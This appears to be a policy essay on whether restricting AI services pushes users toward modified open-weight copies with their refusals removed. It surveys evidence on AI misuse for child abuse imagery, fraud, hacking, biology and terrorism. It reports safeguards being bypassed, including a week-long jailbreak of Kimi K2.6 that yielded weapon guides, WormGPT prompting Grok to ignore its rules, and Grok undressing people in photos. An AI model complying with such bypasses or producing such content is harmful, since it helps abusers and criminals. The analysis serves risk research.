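Researchers could read the system prompt, the standing instructions for how a model should behave, for roughly a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity, or about 2% of all the models they observed. The true share could be higher or lower because they couldn't read the other prompts. A prompt that could enable harm is also not proof that anyone did harm with it, since a fraud researcher might write much the same prompt as a fraudster.

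Counting exposed servers misses most copies that people run at home, because their owners don't make them accessible to strangers. Some owners may have exposed their servers by mistake, and the researchers warned that hackers could take these over to write spam or phishing messages. The hackers would then be running a model on hardware and electricity that somebody else pays for. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne complained that the industry was ignoring this "surplus capacity", some of which he described as obviously criminal.

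### Why people choose a modified copy

These counts don't show why people chose a modified copy or what they used before, and there doesn't seem to be a published survey on either question. WXXI News found only anecdotes. For example, some people said they wanted to make pornography, and a user on a cybercrime forum recommended a modification tool to another user who was planning scam calls. Modified models also have lawful uses in security research, and law enforcement can use them to simulate attacks. The tool's author objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask, and some of his users probably agree.

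Price does little to explain why people choose a modified version of an open model, because the unmodified version is also free. But not everyone who chooses the modified version wants fewer refusals. A beginner may follow an online guide or pick the most popular version.

Download records could provide better evidence if someone collected them at the right time. When Anthropic suddenly shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a researcher could have checked whether downloads of modified models rose more than downloads of the unmodified originals. A rise in both would have suggested that people wanted any replacement, while a rise only in the modified models would have suggested demand for fewer refusals. But Hugging Face shows only the past month's downloads and the total so far, as Sokhansanj notes, so anyone who wants daily figures has to start saving them before the restriction begins.

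### What hosting websites can do

A few accounts supply most of the downloads, so Hugging Face could make modified models much harder to find by removing those accounts. It can restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes, but an uncensored model is often a general-purpose model that refuses less. GitHub, which hosts software, has a similar problem with modification tools. It told The Irish Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows code that people could use to develop attacks because such code has educational value.

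Copies of a model often remain available after the original site deletes it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined a 4chan community that makes sexual images of real people with AI. On one sharing website that the community used, 99.6% of the models had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, a site for image models. The original site had deleted 63.0% of them at least once, but people could still download them through other links. The sharing website may attract deleted models because it keeps them available, so 63.0% is probably not typical of image models in general. The study is still good evidence that a determined community can preserve the models it wants. The researchers conclude that websites should focus on stopping harmful models before they are published.

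That is difficult with language models because anyone who has an open model can make a new modified copy. NovelAI could claim that the people sharing its files had no right to them, but a developer whose licence allows people to alter and redistribute its model has much weaker grounds for complaint. The author of the modification tool told WXXI News that he was preparing to keep it available if large websites took modified models down.

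### What developers can leave out

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data makes a modified copy less useful for some kinds of harm. In the earlier invented example, a restriction stopped lowering harm once more than one in six of the displaced uses moved to copies. If filtering halved the harm from a copy, that threshold would rise to one in three. A provider could then restrict its service with less risk of increasing harm.

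Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told The Irish Times that filtering might leave a model "naive" and unable to recognise malicious use. This is a real concern for an unmodified model, which needs to recognise a dangerous request to refuse it, but it matters less for a modified copy, which would probably help anyway. The bigger limitation is that filtering affects only new models. People can keep using older ones that were trained on the dangerous material, and developers elsewhere may not filter at all.

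### Export controls and the companies that host models

American export controls have mostly dealt with closed models. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that restricted exports of some closed models' weights but exempted published weights. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Khawam reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time. Both services had filters, and every downloadable copy of a model remained available after the order.

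Later in 2026, some officials suggested controls on Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Lawfare also reports talk of making companies liable for hosting these models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions are "on the table".

Rules for hosts could lead some customers to run their own copies, because cheap hosted open models keep many from needing to. If a rule made American hosts drop Chinese models, most customers would probably switch to another hosted model or a cheap closed one. Some would use a foreign host, and a few with suitable hardware might download the weights. Fewer people would use Chinese models, but a slightly larger share of them would do so where nobody can see misuse.

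An article in *Just Security* argues that restricting American open models would lead governments, universities and startups that can't afford to rely on closed systems to build on Chinese models instead. That would change where most modified copies come from, but might do little to reduce their number. *Tech Policy Press* also opposes a ban, but argues that open models should face the same duty to reduce risk before release as closed ones.

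Export controls also do little about domestic misuse, as noted in another Just Security article. Someone in Ohio can download an American model, remove its refusals and use it to defraud a neighbour without anything crossing a border.

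## What is known about the harm

People have used AI models to make sexual images of children, run frauds and plan attacks. Much of this misuse has nothing to do with displacement. To blame a harmful act on a restriction, an investigator would have to show three things:

1. The person used an unsafeguarded copy.
2. They used it because a price, ban or refusal had kept them off a safeguarded service.
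3. They would have done less harm if that service had kept them as a customer.

No published case appears to meet all three conditions. Researchers know a fair amount about which tools people have misused, much less about why they chose them, and almost nothing about what they would have done otherwise.

### Harm compared with what

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a method for assessing it. They ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to name the threat, estimate how common it already was, list the existing defences, show what open models add, say how easily defenders could adapt, and state their assumptions. They checked earlier studies of cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse against this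 standard and found too little research to say how large the marginal risk was.

How much harm a modified copy adds depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, a fraudster steals $1,000 a week without AI, $1,200 with a chatbot that refuses the worst requests, and $1,800 with a modified copy. The copy adds $800 a week compared with no AI, but only $600 compared with the chatbot. The $600 is the relevant figure for the displacement argument, which assumes that the fraudster would otherwise have stayed with the chatbot.

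Demonstrations that a model will answer dangerous questions don't settle these questions about harm. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week getting around the limits of Kimi K2.6, which then produced a guide to building a nuclear weapon and a plan for a biological attack. That is a serious failure of the model's safeguards, but the people asking were researchers, and building a weapon takes much more than a guide.

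### Sexual images

The best evidence of harm from unsafeguarded copies concerns sexual images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic abuse material in 2025, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026). Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives a newer count that covers only still images. The 2024 figures below come from subtracting the 2025 totals from the IWF's two-year total of 15,036.

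| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | about 4,500 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | not in the count |

The number of still images that the charity's analysts found fell by about a third in 2025, while the number of videos rose from almost none to thousands. Analysts found more still images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but 2025 was a low year. The charity warns that these counts depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

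Some of this material certainly comes from copies that offenders run themselves. Offenders take a published image model and train a small add-on file for it, often from a few dozen photographs of one child. The file runs offline on an ordinary home computer, and offenders share it with each other. A provider with working filters would not sell this service. IWF analysts found 202 of these add-on models on one dark-web forum in December 2025, and some reproduced the likeness of identified victims.

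It is much harder to say what share of the images came from such copies. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* links the rise in videos to several open video models released in 2025, which offenders took up immediately. The charity says it doesn't record this and is relying on what its analysts have seen. According to Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026), analysts label an image as AI-made if it contains obvious mistakes, the victim says it is AI-made, or its creator left information about how they made it. Only the last is likely to identify the tool, and offenders can remove that information from the file. The analysts also found companion websites that generated criminal images during a chat. Members of the public had reached some of these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. Those visitors were using a hosted service, whatever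 model the site ran.

Adults are victims too. An Oxford study, *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), searched Hugging Face and Civitai for add-ons that depict identifiable people and found almost 35,000, mostly on Civitai. Of these, 96% targeted women, and many had descriptions indicating that they were meant for making sexual images without consent. The websites' terms prohibited them. The study counted add-ons rather than images or victims, and the number of images made with each add-on could range from none to thousands.

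Price has little to do with this harm, because a cheaper subscription doesn't help someone whose requests the service refuses. Refusals may well be why such people use copies, but the victims would have been no better off if the closed service had made the images.

In January 2026, users asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to undress people in photographs, and it often did. Grok was a closed service, but its safeguards were weak. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. X first limited the image tool on its platform to paying subscribers. A fee gives the company a payment record and puts off casual users, but it doesn't make the model refuse. Within days, X added further restrictions on editing pictures of real people.

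### Fraud and hacking

Criminals can buy chatbots advertised as unrestricted. In 2023, the security company Netenrich found one called FraudGPT on sale for $200 a month or $1,700 a year. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks found another, WormGPT 4, for $50 a month. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, and modified open models are free to download. People who pay more for the unrestricted services want a chatbot that doesn't refuse requests or keep records for the police, and they'd rather not set one up themselves.

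Some of these services run on open models and others on closed ones. When Cato Networks examined two more versions of WormGPT in 2025, it concluded that one used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, and the other used xAI's Grok with instructions to ignore its rules. Zilong Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, collected 212 criminal services and projects built on language models. They identified eight underlying models, including uncensored open models and commercial ones whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed. Buyers often can't tell which kind they have paid for. The developer of a closed model can still detect the seller's account and close it.

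These services show that refusals create a market for tools that don't refuse, but we can't tell from them how much extra crime results. A fraudster who buys one may write better emails than before, or may have spent $50 on something no better than a free chatbot.

Copies are getting better at hacking, at least in tests. Before Kimi K3's weights came out, the British and American institutes tested it on a simulated attack with 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5 (Hadley, *Guardrails Under Test*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute has estimated that two open models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber tests. Stephen Casper puts the gap at about six months in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He expected an open model to match the hacking skills of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6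 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

Defenders can use even a six-month lag to find and fix flaws. Companies in Project Glasswing spent the spring and summer of 2026 finding flaws with a model that attackers could not download. A copy can't later exploit any flaw they fixed before open models caught up. Small organisations that install updates slowly, or not at all, benefit much less from the delay.

The best-documented AI hacking campaigns used closed models. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November, it reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Both attackers could have used open models that no company was monitoring, but they may have preferred Claude because it was more capable.

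Criminals can use stolen accounts to get the stronger model without paying for it. In early 2025, Microsoft took legal action against a network it called Storm-2139, which had used leaked customer credentials to reach Microsoft's AI services. The group bypassed the safeguards and resold access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. These buyers used the stolen service instead of a modified copy. A price cut would have made no difference to them because they weren't paying Microsoft.

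### Biological weapons

Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack in which an unsafeguarded copy helped. The existing evidence is a small number of experiments on whether language models help people at all.

In a 2024 study, Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, had small teams plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams could use only the internet, while others could also use a language model. Experts who rated the plans found no significant difference between the two groups. The study used models from 2023 and did not test laboratory work, where many people expect a novice to fail.

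*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants tried tasks that together resembled the steps of building a virus. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the people with language models (about four people) and 6.6% of those without (about five).

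With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, it would have needed around 320 people in each group, about four times as many as it had. On single tasks, though, the group with language models did better on four of the five. For example, 69% of that group grew cells, compared with 55% of the other group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the data were consistent with anything from a slight drop to more than a doubling.

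The models in the trial are also well behind those of late 2026. If open models trail the closed frontier by four to eight months, a copy with roughly their abilities became available around the start of 2026. The trial is therefore a fair guide to what a novice could have done with a good open model in early 2026. It provides little evidence about the copies that people can download now, and nobody has published a similar trial with newer models.

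It also does not cover people who already have some training. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in a 2025 RAND paper that current models do raise the risk, because developers had overestimated how much of the necessary skill people can learn only through lab work. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a similar warning from CNAS, a Washington think tank, that a model that can explain why an experiment failed could speed up a group's work. The paper also concludes that its own estimates are especially uncertain for biological terrorism.

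The public evidence of people seeking this kind of help comes mostly from closed services. For example, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support weapons work. Those users had not switched to a copy without safeguards, perhaps because they wanted the better model or didn't expect anyone to notice. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices.

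### Violent extremism

The evidence on terrorism consists of anecdotes, lists of cases and tests of what models will output. Tech Against Terrorism has listed more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help. The cases involve at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The published totals don't separate open models from closed ones or show how many of the deaths would have happened without AI.

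A few cases involve, or may involve, a model without safeguards. WXXI News, citing the Counter Extremism Project, which monitors extremist groups, mentions someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. The person may have been boasting, and the AI could just as easily have been a website as a local copy. Casper refers to an attack in India in which people consulted AI models about poisons such as ricin, but does not identify the models.

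The most detailed account of a terrorist group's use of AI suggests that the group used closed services. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. There were 27 interviews, according to a partial reprint in Homeland Security News Wire. The former members said they had used major frontier systems to improve bombs, operate captured weapons, study failed attacks and avoid detection, and that AI had been important in learning to arm drones.

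These accounts rely on former fighters' memories, and some of the fighters may have exaggerated. But the accounts are unusually useful because they don't depend on any company's records. If they are right, one of the world's deadliest groups didn't need a modified copy to get help. Many of its questions may have looked harmless on their own. Juelich gives the example of learning to jump a motorcycle, which the fighters did to cross defensive trenches.

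Tech Against Terrorism sent single questions to 27 models, 23 open and four closed, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond an ordinary web search. The models complied with 17% of requests when the user openly stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the same user claimed to be a researcher. Two modified models in the sample complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

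Whether a model was open or closed didn't predict how well it refused harmful requests. The two safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. An unmodified copy of Falcon3 on a laptop may therefore refuse more of these requests than some paid services. The test covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and the questions were simple, with no follow-up, so a determined user would probably get more help from every model. In November 2026, US government auditors reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when investigators prompted them.

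Hadley nevertheless expects terrorists to move towards modified copies. Terrorists have usually favoured technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. He argues that a frontier model without refusals, running on private hardware, fits this description and also appeals because nobody can watch it or switch it off. This overstates how cheap and simple such a model is to run. The chips needed for a model as large as Kimi K3 cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a group hiding in a forest would struggle to power them. Hadley also describes a more realistic scenario, in which someone with money hosts a modified frontier model in a country whose government tolerates it, and anyone with an account can use it.

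CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will adopt AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, and that the effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If so, most will use whatever AI is on their phones, which is now usually a closed chatbot or an app built on a hosted model.

### Why closed services dominate the record

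Most of the well-documented cases of misuse involve closed models. People may misuse these models more, but the pattern could also reflect a difference in reporting, since providers can publish reports of misuse on their own services, while misuse of a local copy leaves no record with a provider. Bengio and colleagues note that the evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks comes from analyses by AI companies, and that systematic data on how common or severe criminal misuse is remains limited.

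The bias could be large enough to make closed services look more misused than local copies when the opposite is true. In the invented example below, three times as many people misuse local copies as misuse a closed service, but the closed service accounts for ten times as many reports.

| Where the misuse happens | People misusing a model | Share that anyone detects | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
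| Closed service | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Local copies | 300 | 1% | 3 |

Now suppose the provider introduces identity checks and half of its 100 misusers leave. Thirty give up and 20 move to local copies. The provider's reported cases fall from 30 to 15, and it announces that misuse has halved. But the total number of misusers has fallen only from 400 to 370. If the 20 who moved do much more harm with a copy, total harm may have risen. A provider that judges a restriction by its own abuse reports will therefore tend to think it worked, even if total harm has not fallen.

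Other sources miss different things. The IWF looks for images wherever they appear, so it can find the output of a local copy, but only after someone shares it. Researchers who monitor criminal forums hear about uncensored models because people discuss them there, but a fraudster who uses ChatGPT to translate emails has no reason to mention it. These sources may make copies look more important than they are.

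Police investigations could provide a fairer sample. When officers seize a computer, they can look for model files and saved conversations and ask companies for the suspect's account records. Police would miss the criminals they never catch, but they wouldn't automatically find one kind of model more often than the other. If they recorded which model a suspect used and whether the suspect had first tried a service that refused, researchers could begin to estimate how often refusals lead people to copies. Court cases take years, so the results would cover models that were already old.

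### Harm to people who mean no harm

An ordinary person who moves to a copy may be worse off in ways unrelated to crime. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It said it had worked with clinicians to improve the model's replies and had expanded access to crisis helplines. If a million people used local models instead, 1,500 of them would have such conversations each week at the same rate. The developer couldn't learn from those conversations or correct a bad pattern of replies.

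How much protection a person in crisis would lose depends on the copy. An unmodified model may still suggest a helpline, because its developer trained it to. A model altered to stop refusing may be less likely to push back when someone describes a plan to hurt themselves. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, told WXXI News that some modified models respond to violent plans with cheerful encouragement, and he worried about the effect on people with no other company. He was talking about violence towards others, but a lonely person in crisis could get the same encouragement.

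Closed chatbots have also failed vulnerable people. Parents have accused them of encouraging children to harm themselves, and some have sued. Using a closed service doesn't guarantee good help, and some people who leave one may still get good help elsewhere. No study seems to have compared what happens to vulnerable people on the two kinds of model.

People who run a model at home also have to maintain the software and avoid malicious model files, which customers of a closed service don't have to do. In 2024, the security company Wiz found a flaw in the free program Ollama that let an attacker take over some servers. Ollama's developers fixed it within days, but each user had to install the new version. That same year, another company, JFrog, found about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code.

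Long before language models, software companies had to make a related choice about whether to give security updates to people with pirated copies. Malicious programs spread from unpatched computers to others. *Let the Pirates Patch?* (August and Tunca, 2008) models the choice. If a company lets pirates install updates, its paying customers share the network with fewer infected machines, but pirated copies become more attractive. In the model, withholding updates is more profitable when security risks are high and the law against piracy is weakly enforced, or when many people are inclined to pirate. When updates are cheap and easy to install, the company earns most by giving them to everyone.

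That result concerns the company's profit, and the most profitable policy may leave the public with more infected computers. The lesson applies fairly directly to AI software such as Ollama, whose makers already give fixes to everyone, but less well to a model's refusals. A developer can publish a safer version of an open model for free, and a school or small business might install it, but someone who went looking for a model that never refuses will keep the old one.

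### Predictions about the first major attack

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could lead to a major AI-assisted attack by cyber, biological or chemical means. They count an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. They finish with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

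Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he expects the first such attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He thinks a closed model with the full set of safeguards is very hard to misuse consistently, whereas removing an open-weight model's refusals costs at most a few thousand dollars.

The prediction would be wrong if the attacker used a closed model with strong safeguards. But people would have to agree beforehand which models have strong safeguards. Otherwise, critics could call any closed model poorly protected after someone used it in an attack. The government auditors' success with four leading chatbots suggests that people are likely to disagree about which models qualify. Casper's timing is harder to test. He said that the risks were credible within months or a year or two, if not already, and a 2027 without an attack wouldn't contradict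 that.

Even a correct prediction would not settle the displacement argument. An attack with an open-weight model would show that such models can contribute to a disaster, but investigators would still have to find out whether the attacker had first tried a closed service and left because of a refusal, a ban or the price. If the attacker had an account, the provider's records may show this, but only if it kept them long enough. Anthropic kept traffic from Fable 5 for 30 days, and someone preparing a complicated attack could easily have stopped using the service months before carrying it out.
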